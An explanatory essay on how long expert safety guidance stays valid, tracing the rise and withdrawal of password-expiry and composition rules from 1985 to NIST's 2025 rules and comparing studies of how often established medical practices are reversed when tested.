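# How long expert safety guidance stays valid in fast-moving technical fields

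## What it means for safety guidance to go stale

Safety guidance is published expert advice on how to avoid harm, such as which drug a doctor should give after a heart attack or which tests an AI developer should run before releasing a model. Some of it holds for decades, but experts later take some of it back, as they did with the rule that people must change their passwords at regular intervals. The rule was common in security policies and looked sensible because a stolen password would soon stop working. British government guidance came out against it in 2015. *The problems with forcing regular password expiry* (Emma W, 2016), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained that people who must keep changing their passwords tend to pick a new one much like the old, which attackers can often work out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now forbids forced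 periodic changes in its rules for logging in to government services, and requires a new password only when there is evidence that the old one has leaked (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Identity Guidelines*).

Guidance is stale once informed experts would no longer give it, whether or not anyone has changed the text. Estimating how often or how soon today's confident advice will go stale requires cases to count and a rule for counting them. The number of revisions only roughly indicates how much advice has gone stale, because an outdated rule can stay on an official website for years, and a committee can rewrite a rule that was still sound.

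### Who issues guidance, and how far it binds

Medical societies convene panels to write clinical guidelines, which are only loosely binding. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write in the preface to their 2016 guideline on artery disease of the legs that guidelines suit most patients in most circumstances and "should not replace clinical judgment". They also accept that regulators and insurers may use guidelines, which gives the advice more force than the word "guideline" suggests.

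A standard is guidance agreed by a recognised standards body and meant for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, take their definition from two of the largest such bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which require both consensus and formal approval. Standards start out voluntary, but governments often write laws that refer to them, which makes them binding on everyone the law covers. The European Union's AI Act takes a milder approach, under which a company that follows the relevant European standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. Either arrangement makes a stale recommendation harder to remove, because companies and regulators have by then organised their work around it.

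AI developers' safety frameworks are the newest of these documents. In a framework, a company sets out the level of capability at which its models could pose severe risks to the public, how it will test for that level, and what it will do if a model reaches it. The company can revise its framework whenever it likes. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It finds that the frameworks can adapt quickly but often don't explain why a threshold was set where it was, while the standards are rigorous but change too slowly for the technology. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC reviews its own every three to twelve years.

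NIST's login rules don't fit neatly into any of these categories. NIST writes them for federal agencies, and private organisations may adopt or ignore them. Their force also varies from line to line: Temoshok and colleagues use "shall" for a requirement that allows no deviation and "should" for a course they prefer but do not require. It is therefore more useful to count individual recommendations than whole documents.

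Strong wording is a poor guide to how well evidence supports a recommendation. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reviews 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, which contain nearly 11,000 recommendations. Guideline panels put 48.9% of them in the strongest class, but only 14.1% rested on the best grade of evidence, and 46.0% rested on the lowest, which includes expert opinion.

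### How a recommendation can change

Editing only the wording of guidance does not change the advice. Some earlier editions of NIST's rules used "tokens" for what the current edition calls "authenticators", and the new term did not require anyone to do anything differently.

A refinement keeps the guidance's aim but changes a number, a condition or the scope. TechSpot reported that NIST's draft of the current rules required passwords of at least eight characters and recommended fifteen. The final text requires fifteen wherever a password is the only thing protecting an account.

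Guidance weakens when its publisher keeps the advice but insists on it less. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases. In 2005 the association listed morbid obesity as a reason not to transplant a liver. By 2013 it treated obesity as only a relative reason, which doctors should weigh against others.

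A replacement happens when a better practice takes the place of a sound one. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, give the example of tenecteplase replacing alteplase as a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Patients given alteplase had still received an effective treatment.

Reversals are worse, because the people who followed the advice gained nothing or were harmed. In 2003 the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recommended antibiotics before certain procedures to prevent a heart infection in high-risk patients. Five years later it no longer recommended them for that purpose.

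Finally, guideline writers often drop a recommendation from a new edition without replacing it. Mark Neuman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues took 619 recommendations of the strongest class from eleven American heart guidelines and looked for each one in the next edition. According to Medical Xpress (2014), they found that the guideline writers had kept 80.0%, downgraded 8.9%, reversed 0.3% and omitted 10.8%, or about 67 recommendations. Omissions are hard to interpret because they might mean that the advice had become too obvious to print, that it had moved to another guideline, or that the committee had lost faith in it.

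The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as failure. It is 0.3% if only reversals count, 20% if every recommendation that did not carry over counts, and about 10% if omitted recommendations are left out of the calculation altogether. If Neuman's team had counted whole guidelines instead of individual recommendations, the rate would have been 100%, because all eleven had been revised. Penn Today, the university's news service, reported that four in five recommendations "remained valid". This slightly overstates the finding, which was that committees had kept those recommendations, because committees sometimes keep recommendations that nobody has rechecked.

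Researchers also define "reversal" differently. Gholami and colleagues require that the same society later advise against the practice and put no new recommendation in its place. They still count the obesity case as a reversal, although it reads more like a weakening. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) look at trials instead of guidelines. They define a medical reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. A practice can meet that definition while every guideline still recommends it.

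### Wrong from the start, or overtaken by events

Advice that was right when experts gave it can become outdated as the world changes, which is different from advice that was never right. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) made this distinction in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*. They took the main conclusions of 474 papers on liver disease, published between 1945 and 1999, and asked a panel of liver specialists to classify each as still true, obsolete but not false, or false, without knowing who wrote the papers or when. In the 2009 update, 60% of the conclusions were still true, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. These were research findings, not recommendations, but the similar shares of obsolete and false conclusions suggest that neither kind of failure is rare.

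Forced password changes are mostly an example of advice that was wrong from the start. Emma W mainly argues that the rule's supporters failed to consider human behaviour, and people presumably chose lazy variations on their old passwords from the day the rule came in. But she also argues that circumstances have changed, because people can cope with demanding rules for a handful of passwords and they now have dozens.

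NIST's rules contain a clearer case of advice overtaken by events. One way to confirm a login was to show the same code on the user's computer and phone, and ask the user to compare the two and tap "approve". Attackers learned to send repeated requests until the annoyed user approved one without comparing the codes, so Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept the method. Aspirin may be a medical example. Doctors once recommended it to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, but newer trials led experts to withdraw the advice. Sensible Medicine's *Should evidence come with an expiration date?* suggests that aspirin may have lost some of its value because patients in the newer trials lived more healthily and had their risks under better control. If so, the old trials were accurate about the patients they enrolled.

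Advice can be wrong from the start or become wrong when circumstances change, and the two failures call for different precautions. More testing before publication would catch the first kind, and the longer advice has stood up to serious testing, the less likely it seems to have been wrong from the start. Early testing cannot protect against changes that have not happened yet, so the only defence is to keep watching for them.

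### Three delays

Between the day experts publish a bad recommendation and the day people stop following it, three separate waits go by.

First, somebody has to produce contrary evidence. That may take a long time simply because nobody looks, so an untested rule can seem durable.

Next, the publisher has to act on the evidence. The US Institute of Medicine has said that guideline writers should update when new evidence calls for it. *Preoperative management of antiplatelet drugs for a coronary artery stent* discusses two questions that advice leaves open: how much new evidence should prompt an update, and how a committee can then produce one quickly. In practice, updates often follow a fixed schedule. The two American heart associations review new data twice a year but generally publish full revisions every five years.

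Studies that compare one edition with the next measure these first two waits together. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested that doctors consider the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis. In 2018 it stated that the evidence did not support the drug, citing nine randomised trials. The eight years between the editions include both the time researchers took to run the trials and the time the college took to respond, and the two dates alone don't show how long each took.

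The last wait is between the revised text and changed practice. Niven and colleagues use the term de-adoption for when people stop doing something they had previously taken up. In September 2024 Matt Hickford submitted *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a comment on NIST's draft. He wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. In July 2026, eleven years after the British advice, a user of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics' forum was still asking the company to drop the practice, in a post titled *Don't force periodic password expiry*. Two complaints cannot establish how common the problem is, but they show that the last wait can be at least eleven years.

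### Measuring a lifetime

Medical statisticians have developed tools for questions such as how long patients live after a diagnosis, and the basic ones apply to recommendations with little change. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains them. The survival curve, S(t), gives the share of recommendations still valid at time t after publication. The median life is the time at which that share falls to one half. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a still-valid recommendation stops being valid.

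Censoring complicates measuring how long guidance lasts. When a study ends, some recommendations are still valid, and researchers know only that their lifetimes are longer than the time observed so far. Averaging only the lifetimes of the recommendations that failed would make guidance seem much less durable than it is, because the average would leave out the ones that lasted. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each recommendation for as long as researchers can observe it. Suppose ten recommendations are under observation and one fails in year two. The survival estimate drops to 9/10. In year three the study ends for two of the newer ones, both still valid, which leaves seven. If one of the seven fails in year four, the estimate becomes 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%. Treating the two censored recommendations as if they had lasted the full four years would have given 80%.

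The method works only if the cases that can no longer be tracked are no more likely to fail than those that remain. Omitted recommendations may well be more likely to fail, because a committee has a reason to leave out advice it has begun to doubt.

If the hazard rate stays the same from year to year, and λ stands for that rate, the whole curve follows from one number:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

median life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

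If the hazard rate is 0.05, or roughly 5% a year, about 95 of 100 recommendations are still valid after one year, 78 after five and 61 after ten, and the median life is just under 14 years. Doubling the rate to 0.10 halves the median life to about seven years.

It is a simplification to assume that guidance goes stale at a constant rate. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the agency's handbook of engineering statistics, recommends the constant-rate formula for the long middle stretch of a product's life, when early defects and wear are not a concern. Guidance can have both problems. Advice that was wrong from the start may fail soon after somebody tests it properly, and advice that depends on current technology may become more likely to fail as that technology changes.

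Poynard and colleagues' liver research shows that the formula's predictions can be far off. They found that 85% of conclusions survived for 20 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.8% a year. At that rate, 72% should have survived for 40 years, with a median life of about 85 years, but only 52% did, and the median life was 45 years. The rate over the second 20 years was about 2.5% a year, three times the earlier one. Age may not be the whole reason, since only papers from 1969 or before could have reached their fortieth year by 2009, and their methods were weaker than those of later papers. The panel also had to estimate the year in which each failed conclusion had stopped being true. When a rate changes like this, the NIST handbook suggests splitting the time into short periods and giving each its own constant rate.

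## How password rules were adopted, contradicted and withdrawn

In the spring of 1985 the US government published two sets of password rules within seven weeks of each other. The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985) covered military computers that handled classified or sensitive information. The National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985) covered every federal department that used passwords. Both gave passwords a maximum life of one year. The Defense Department recommended that limit, and the Bureau (now NIST) required it.

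### Why experts wanted the rules

A password can leak without its owner noticing. Brand and Makey reasoned that the chance of a leak grows for as long as a password stays in use, so nobody should trust it as proof of identity after a while. Replacing it shuts out anyone who has the old one. The National Bureau of Standards made the same argument and stated that it depends on the new password being "totally independent of the old password", which reduces the remaining risk to zero.

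Brand and Makey's proposal could meet that condition because they wanted computers to generate every password. They wanted this because many passwords that people make up are easy to guess. The Bureau let each organisation decide whether computers, security officers or users would create passwords, and told users to pick at random "if possible". Its one-year limit therefore also applied to passwords that people had made up, and nobody had measured how independent those were of the ones they replaced.

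There was also an argument about guessing, for which Brand and Makey gave a formula:

P = L × R / S

P is the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its life, L is the length of that life, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. Brand and Makey's worked example was a dial-up network that allowed 8.5 guesses a minute. Keeping P down to one in a million over a year required about 4.5 trillion possible passwords, which takes 8.94 random letters, rounded up to nine. Halving the password's life to six months reduced the required length by only about a fifth of a letter, to 8.72, which also rounds up to nine. Brand and Makey remarked that lifetime was not the critical factor as long as people changed passwords once a year.

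Composition rules, which make people mix letters, digits and symbols, rest on the same formula. The 94 printable keyboard characters allow about 29,000 times as many eight-character passwords as 26 letters do. The National Bureau of Standards discouraged all-letter passwords, partly because they tempt people to use names and nicknames. A larger S provides that much gain only if people use the extra characters unpredictably.

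### What NIST's appendix told people to do

Press accounts often trace modern password rules to an eight-page appendix that Bill Burr of NIST wrote in 2003. In the usual version, he told people to mix character types and change their passwords every 90 days.

The 2003 date is slightly off, though Burr may well have done the writing that year. Burr, Polk and Dodson circulated a draft, *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (2004), in January 2004. *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006), a corrected edition, dates the first final version to June 2004 and lists the changes made since then. None of them alters the substance of the appendix.

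The appendix describes a method for estimating how hard a password is to guess and does not include the 90-day rule. The method measures difficulty in bits of entropy, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A password of eight random keyboard characters has 52 bits, or about 2^52 possible values. Passwords that people choose are much weaker. To estimate their strength, Burr and colleagues drew on experiments that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951, in which people tried to guess the next letter of an English text. They counted four bits for the first character, two for each of the next seven and 1.5 for each of the next twelve, which gave an eight-character password 18 bits. They added six bits if a composition rule forced people to use capitals and non-letters, and up to six more if the system rejected passwords found in a large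 dictionary, so an eight-character password could have at most 30.

NIST then capped the chance that an attacker who knew only a username could guess the password during its life. At the second of its four security levels, the cap was 1 in 16,384. Organisations could choose to meet it by requiring longer passwords, limiting failed logins or shortening the password's life. In one example, a system requires 30-bit passwords, locks an account for 24 hours after six failed attempts and makes people change passwords every two years. An attacker gets 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 guesses in that time, but the cap allows about 65,000, so the password could have stayed in use for almost 30 years. In the appendix's only other example with a fixed interval, people change passwords every ten years.

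Burr and his co-authors called the similarity between passwords and English text "a big assumption" and asked readers to treat the results as a very rough rule of thumb. They would have preferred to study a large collection of real passwords, but administrators were reluctant to provide them. They also predicted that people would get round composition rules by putting the capital at the start and the punctuation at the end, or by writing "$" for "s". They thought rules that forced passwords to look random would backfire because people would write the passwords down and stick them to their monitors. The January 2004 draft already contained all of this. Even so, they gave composition rules a six-bit bonus, which multiplies the estimated number of guesses by 64, while describing the likely benefit as modest.

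### Where ninety days came from

NIST's method can yield a 90-day password life, although it doesn't specify one. *Access Control*, a document from California State University San Marcos, lists several password settings that meet NIST's lowest level. One combines eight characters, a composition rule, no dictionary check, a 90-day life and a 25-minute lockout after three failed logins. NIST's scoring gives such a password 24 bits, 18 for its length and 6 for the composition rule. The lowest level caps an attacker's chance of guessing the password at 1 in 1,024, which allows 2^14, or 16,384, guesses. Three guesses every 25 minutes come to 15,552 in 90 days, just under the limit, and 17,280 in 100 days, over it.

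The university's next example has a 50-minute lockout and a 180-day password life, and it gives an attacker the same number of guesses as the previous one. An organisation could halve forced password changes by making people who were locked out after mistyping their passwords wait another 25 minutes. Few employees who had to invent a new password every quarter probably knew about this trade-off.

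STIG Viewer's *IAIA 1* reproduces a US defence requirement that people change their passwords at least every ninety days and mix letters, digits and special characters in them. It is unclear who first chose ninety days, but the figure seems to have come from organisations writing their own policies, and people later blamed NIST for it.

"Much of what I did I now regret," Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2017, after he had retired. He said that NIST's administrators had refused his request for real passwords to study, and that he had relied on a white paper from the 1980s. His complaint about missing data matches what he and his colleagues wrote at the time. He was arguably too hard on himself about forced password changes, since the shortest interval in his appendix was two years.

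### What people did when their passwords expired

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter finally tested the independence condition in 2010. For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, they obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where they worked. People had used the accounts between 2004 and 2009 for email, payroll and other private services. The university made them choose a new password every three months and barred them from reusing one within a year. Each password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. The researchers had between four and fifteen passwords for each account, in the order its owner had chosen them.

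The team first unscrambled 31,075 of the passwords, about 61%. That left 7,752 accounts with at least one known password and a later one to attack. They then wrote programs that made small changes to an old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", capitalising a letter, doubling a symbol or moving a block of digits to the front. Trying the most likely changes first saves a lot of time, so they worked out a good order on four fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test.

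An attacker who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can test guesses offline, as fast as a computer will run. This way, the programs found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each success. The best set contained 534 small changes, which the programs combined up to three at a time. An attacker who has to type guesses into a login page gets far fewer tries. For this case, Zhang and colleagues used only the 50 most productive changes, one at a time. The most productive was replacing the first "1" with a "2". Together, the 50 changes broke 17% of accounts, with just over four guesses on average for each success. With a limit of five guesses, the figure was 13%.

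People were also consistent in how they changed their passwords. When an account's owner had already made a new password by tweaking an old one, the offline attack worked 63% of the time.

One result suggests that requiring strong passwords and requiring regular changes worked against each other. The researchers sorted accounts by password strength, using NIST's entropy method. The offline attack broke 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next fifth, but between 40% and 44% of each of the three strongest groups. The researchers suggested that people who have worked hard to create a good password are unwilling to do it again three months later, so they adjust the old one, but said this explanation needed more testing.

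The 41% may be somewhat high for the university as a whole. Zhang and colleagues left out 2,622 accounts because they had no usable starting password for them, and people whose passwords are hard to crack may also be better at replacing them. If the attack had failed on all of those accounts, the overall rate would have been about 31%. On the other hand, their list of changes was far from complete, and they expected a longer one to crack more passwords. Expiry still locked the attacker out of most accounts, though it was much less effective than its supporters had assumed.

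### What a completely new password would gain

Suppose people did as the 1985 authors hoped and chose a fresh random password every time. The benefit against guessing would still be small, as the 1985 formula itself implies. Take an attacker who can try a tenth of all possible passwords in a year. If the password stays the same all year, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding it. If the owner changes it every quarter, the attacker has four separate chances of 2.5%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

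1 − (1 − 0.025)^4 ≈ 9.6%

Three forced changes have lowered the attacker's chance of guessing the password by less than half a percentage point. Expiry helps more against an attacker who can try every possible password within the year, because quarterly changes lower that attacker's chance from 100% to 68%. But a password that weak needs to be longer, and each random letter added makes the search take 26 times as long. In 2015, the Canadian computer scientists Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot concluded that the security advantage of expiry was minor at best.

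The remaining case is the stolen password, which was the original reason for the rule. Even there, expiry helps only if the thief is patient. A defender of expiry whom Zhang and colleagues quote conceded that it does nothing against an attacker who wants to do all the damage at once.

There is less evidence for a further claim that critics of expiry sometimes make, that it leads people to choose weaker passwords. Zhang and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable set of passwords from an organisation without expiry. In 2018, Hana Habib and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed people about their workplace passwords. The answers suggested that forced changes had not made passwords notably weaker or stronger, though people may not describe their own passwords accurately. It is well established that many new passwords are easy to work out from the old ones, but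 doubtful that they are also weaker against an attacker who has never seen the old ones.

### Length against symbols

An alternative to composition rules is to require longer passwords. In NIST's 2004 table, a 16-character password with no other rules has 30 bits of entropy, the same as an eight-character password that satisfies a composition rule and a dictionary check. Saranga Komanduri and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, tested both kinds of policy in 2011 by having large numbers of people create passwords online. The 16-character policy produced less predictable passwords than the eight-character policy with the extra rules, and people found it easier to use.

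So NIST's method had overrated composition rules relative to length, for much the same reason Burr and his colleagues had given. When a policy requires a capital letter and a symbol, people put them in the positions an attacker would try first.

### Withdrawal in stages

NIST had a chance to respond to the North Carolina study fourteen months later, when it published a revision of the whole document in December 2011. Morgan (2011), in a mailing-list message titled *Password scheme design tool*, noted that the new edition had grown from 54 pages to 109 and still had "a lot of material about password entropy".

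In September 2015, the British government advised against regular password changes. NIST followed in June 2017 with a new edition that dropped the entropy table. NIST said organisations "should not" require periodic changes or impose composition rules, and it required passwords to have at least eight characters. Because "should not" expresses only a preference, an agency could keep its 90-day rule and still comply.

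In the July 2025 edition, which followed a four-year revision, Temoshok and colleagues closed that gap by writing "shall not" for both practices. They also raised the minimum length to 15 characters for a password used alone, and kept it at eight for one used with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Under the 2004 scoring, a 15-character password with no other rules has 28.5 bits of entropy, and an eight-character password with a composition rule has 24. NIST no longer scores passwords that way. It says entropy is hard to estimate when people choose their own passwords, so it relies mainly on length. It adds that neither length nor complexity helps against phishing or software that records keystrokes.

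| Date | Publisher | Regular changes | Length and composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1985 | US Defense Department | Recommended at least yearly | Computer-generated, at least 6 characters |
| May 1985 | National Bureau of Standards | Required at least yearly | At least 4 characters |
| June 2004 | NIST | No fixed interval; one way to limit guessing | Extra credit for mixed characters |
| September 2015 | UK government | Advised against | Simpler rules encouraged |
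| June 2017 | NIST | "Should not" | At least 8 characters; composition rules "should not" |
| July 2025 | NIST | "Shall not" | At least 15 characters alone, 8 with a second factor; composition rules "shall not" |

NIST withdrew the National Bureau of Standards document, including its government-wide one-year limit, on 8 February 2005, a date missing from the table. This was more than five years before anyone had measured whether expiry worked. Organisations continued to expire passwords after the withdrawal, as the University of North Carolina did throughout the period that Zhang and colleagues studied, so the rule lasted much longer in practice than the withdrawal date suggests.

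### The advice that lasted

Several recommendations from 1985 are still in force, usually in a stricter form.

- Limit guessing. Brand and Makey wanted systems to accept between one login attempt a second and one a minute. The 2004 edition capped the attacker's chance of success over the password's life, and Temoshok and colleagues still require a limit on failed attempts.
- Replace a password that may have leaked. The National Bureau of Standards allowed one working day from the first suspicion. The 2025 edition requires a change whenever there is evidence of a leak.
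- Keep stored passwords unreadable. Brand and Makey recommended scrambling them with a one-way method, and mixing in the username so that two people with the same password would not have matching entries. The modern version is salted hashing, in which the system adds a random value, the salt, before scrambling. Wikipedia's *Password policy* quotes the requirement from NIST's earlier rules, and the 2025 edition keeps it, with a salt of at least 32 bits and a scrambling method that makes every guess expensive.
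- Keep people away from obvious choices. In 1985 this was an instruction to users to avoid passwords related to their own lives. The January 2004 draft had systems check new passwords against at least 1,000 common ones, and the final version raised that to 50,000. The current rules require a blocklist but set no size, because a very long list adds little once the system limits guessing.

The third of these was weak at first. The Bureau required some protection for stored passwords, but one of its sample policies for low-risk systems left them in plain text.

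Other advice from 1985 did not last. Brand and Makey recommended that people memorise their passwords and not write them down. Temoshok and colleagues define a password as something its owner may memorise or record, and they require systems to work with password managers, which store passwords and fill them in.

Most of the advice that lasted is carried out by computers. Limiting login attempts and salting passwords work the same way whether the user is careful or lazy. Expiry, composition rules and the ban on writing passwords down all relied on people to make a repeated effort and follow the spirit of the rule. Four rules that lasted and three that failed are too few to prove a pattern, but rules that depend on people's cooperation should probably be tested on people before they become requirements.

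### How long each step took

The first delay, from May 1985 until good evidence against password expiry arrived in October 2010, was 25.4 years. The second delay, from that evidence to an official response, was 4.9 years for the British government and 6.7 years for NIST, which responded in June 2017. NIST's second delay is 14.8 years if measured to its outright ban in 2025.

These figures depend on what counts as good evidence. In December 1999, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published a study in which half of 139 questionnaire respondents said they used related passwords. Zhang and colleagues call it the best earlier evidence they could find, although it did not show how easily an attacker could exploit the habit. Counting from that study shortens the first delay to 14.6 years and lengthens the second to 17.5, but the total is still about 32 years.

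The process was faster for composition rules. The Carnegie Mellon experiment of May 2011 came 6.9 years after NIST's June 2004 appendix, and NIST responded 6.1 years after the experiment.

The long wait for evidence on expiry had more to do with access to passwords than with the difficulty of the research. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Burr, had an organisation willing to share its old passwords. They began cracking them in October 2009 on one computer, added a second in January, and presented their results in October 2010. If an organisation had shared its old passwords in the 1980s, researchers might have tested the independence condition and found that it did not hold before most offices had a password policy.

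The password case shows how guidance can fail and how long that can take, but it can't be used to estimate how often guidance fails. People tell the story because NIST reversed itself, and any sample of advice chosen because it was reversed will have a failure rate of 100%. The delays can't safely be generalized to other fields either, since a rule withdrawn after 32 years may be famous partly because the withdrawal took so long. Estimating a failure rate requires a set of recommendations chosen without knowing how they would turn out, including those that remained valid.

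## How often established medical practices fail when tested

Medicine comes closer than most fields to having a set of established practices that have been tested. Researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use, so anyone can collect those trials from several years of a medical journal and count the treatments that failed. The cancer specialist Vinay Prasad and colleagues have done this several times. In their best-known count, 40% of the practices failed, though that figure covers only the practices tested and not all of medicine. Later counts came to 24%, 13% and 9%, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

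### How a reversal study works

In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues reviewed all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. They kept the 1,344 that dealt with a medical practice, such as a drug, an operation or a screening test. For each one, they noted whether the practice was new or already in use, and whether it did better than what it was compared with.

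Of these articles, 981 were about new practices and 363 tested existing ones. Of those 363, 138 found that the practice beat a lesser treatment, which Prasad's team called a reaffirmation, and 146 (40%) found that it did no better, which they called a reversal. The other 79 were inconclusive.

A "lesser" treatment can be an older one, a simpler one or nothing at all, and the choice of comparison can decide a trial's result. *Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019) describes a monitor that reads patients' brain waves during surgery to check that they are unconscious. In a trial of 2,463 patients, which the manufacturer paid for, the monitor cut the risk of waking up mid-operation by 82% compared with "routine care". The trial's report barely described that care. Two later trials, with 2,000 and 6,041 patients, compared the monitor with measuring the anaesthetic gas that patients breathe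 out, and it did no better. Bolder counts this as a reversal. Hospitals that already measured the gas had indeed gained nothing from the monitor, but it might still help anaesthetists who don't measure the gas.

### Stockings after a stroke

People who have just had a stroke are prone to blood clots in the deep veins of the legs, and tight stockings looked like a sensible precaution. Herrera-Perez and colleagues trace the idea to German doctors who noticed in the late nineteenth century that clots near the skin disappeared under compression bandages. Doctors were using stockings by the 1930s, and a trial published in 2000 made them popular. National stroke guidelines recommended them, although there was little trial evidence in stroke patients.

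In 2009, Dennis and colleagues tested whether thigh-length stockings prevent deep-vein clots after a stroke. They randomly assigned about 2,500 patients, all within a week of their stroke, to routine care with or without the stockings. Clots developed in 126 patients (10%) with stockings and 133 (10.5%) without. Adverse events were four times as common with stockings (64 against 16).

With groups of that size, chance alone could easily shift the difference by 2.4 percentage points either way, so the stockings might have prevented up to three clots per hundred patients or caused up to two. A small benefit remains possible, but a large one is very unlikely, and the trial found a clear harm. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, concluded in a 2010 review that the evidence did not support routine use.

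Bolder suggests that many reversed practices began with a convincing theory of how the treatment should work and some promising early results. The stockings had both kinds of support for a century.

### Choosing the denominator

Herrera-Perez and colleagues, including Prasad, extended the count to the *Lancet* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* for 2011 to 2017, this time using only randomised trials. When an existing practice failed in a trial, they also looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question, and dropped the case if the review contradicted the trial. This new check removed 19 of 415 candidates and left 396 reversals.

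In this study, 396 of the 1,644 trials that tested existing practices, or 24%, led to a reversal. The rate usually quoted is 13%, which is 396 divided by all 3,017 trials. That total includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which couldn't be reversed because doctors hadn't yet adopted them.

Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals*, found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials that three cancer journals published from 2009 to 2018. Of those trials, 495 tested existing practices, so the reversal rate for existing practices was 13%. They report the rate as 4% of all the trials and suggest that such a small figure means most cancer practices in use have good evidence behind them. The 4% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the other 1,047 trials tested new practices.

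Haslam and colleagues also worked out how long doctors had used each practice before a trial reversed it. The median was nine years and the longest was 50. These are minimums, because the researchers counted from the earliest published proof of use they found. The figures cover only practices that failed, so nine years is not the median life of a cancer treatment.

In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues started with trial findings and followed them forward in time, rather than searching for trials that overturned something. The trial findings came from a service that scans 102 journals each month and sends family doctors short summaries of well-run studies relevant to patients. The researchers took the oldest 408 summaries of randomised trials, from 2002 to 2007, and compared each with what DynaMed, a reference work for doctors, reported on the same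 question in 2019. Two raters judged each pair independently.

Of the 408 findings, 35 (9%) were classified as reversed, 359 as not reversed and 14 as unclear. In *Medical reversals in primary health care*, a master's thesis on the same summaries, Ruchon (2019) had counted 34 reversals, so the classification left a little room for judgement.

| Study | Cases counted | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
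| Prasad and colleagues | 363 articles testing existing practices, one journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 trials of existing practices, three journals, 2003–2017 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 495 trials of existing cancer practices, three journals, 2009–2018 | 64 | 13% |
| Ruchon and colleagues | 408 trial findings from 2002–2007, followed to 2019 | 35 | 9% |

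Unlike the other figures in the table, the 9% includes reversals in both directions. Only 18 of the 35 reversals involved treatments that had seemed to work and were later found not to. The other 17 involved treatments that had seemed useless but turned out to help. Ruchon and colleagues also counted a finding as not reversed when no new evidence had appeared, so some of the 359 findings in that group may be there only because nobody retested them.

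In an earlier study that Ruchon and colleagues describe, John Ioannidis followed up 45 highly cited studies that claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them, or 16%. But about a quarter of the 45 had never been repeated, and excluding those raises the share contradicted to about 21%.

### Which practices get tested and published

Soon after the study came out, Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale, objected to the 40% figure on his website, Science-Based Medicine, because researchers don't choose which practices to test at random. They are more likely to test controversial treatments than well-established ones, and they won't run placebo-controlled trials of some treatments, such as setting broken legs. A treatment that reaches a trial is therefore probably weaker than average.

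In a later post on Science-Based Medicine, Novella raises the possibility that a high failure rate might reflect well on research, because it could mean that scientists are good at spotting questionable practices. He still finds 40% too high and would prefer a rate in single digits. A rate of zero would also worry him, because it would suggest that doctors were waiting too long to adopt useful treatments.

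Money also influences which practices are tested. A company that already sells a treatment has little reason to fund a trial that might show it is useless. Industry alone funded the studies behind 9% of the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, while non-industry funders alone funded those behind 64%. By comparison, industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials on the main American register from 2006 to 2014. However, industry paid for nine of the eleven trials in the oncology study that reversed an expensive new targeted cancer drug, perhaps because few others could afford them.

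Journal editors then choose which finished trials to publish. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who also writes for Science-Based Medicine, noticed that in the 2013 results, 77% of the articles on new practices found them beneficial, compared with 38% of the articles on existing ones. He suspected that the *New England Journal* is more likely to receive and publish striking results, meaning new treatments that work and old ones that don't.

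The oncology study lends this some support. Of its 548 trials with negative results, 480 tested new practices and 68 tested existing ones. In the cancer journals, 46% of the new practices and 14% of the existing ones failed, compared with 17% and 40% in the *New England Journal*. Cancer medicine may simply be different, but the choice of journal probably explains some of the reversal.

Reversals can also be missed when trials go unpublished. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published. US regulators approved the drug olaratumab for a rare cancer in 2016 based on a small trial. In 2019 a larger trial found no survival benefit, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Haslam and colleagues left it off their list of reversals because the full results had not yet appeared in a journal.

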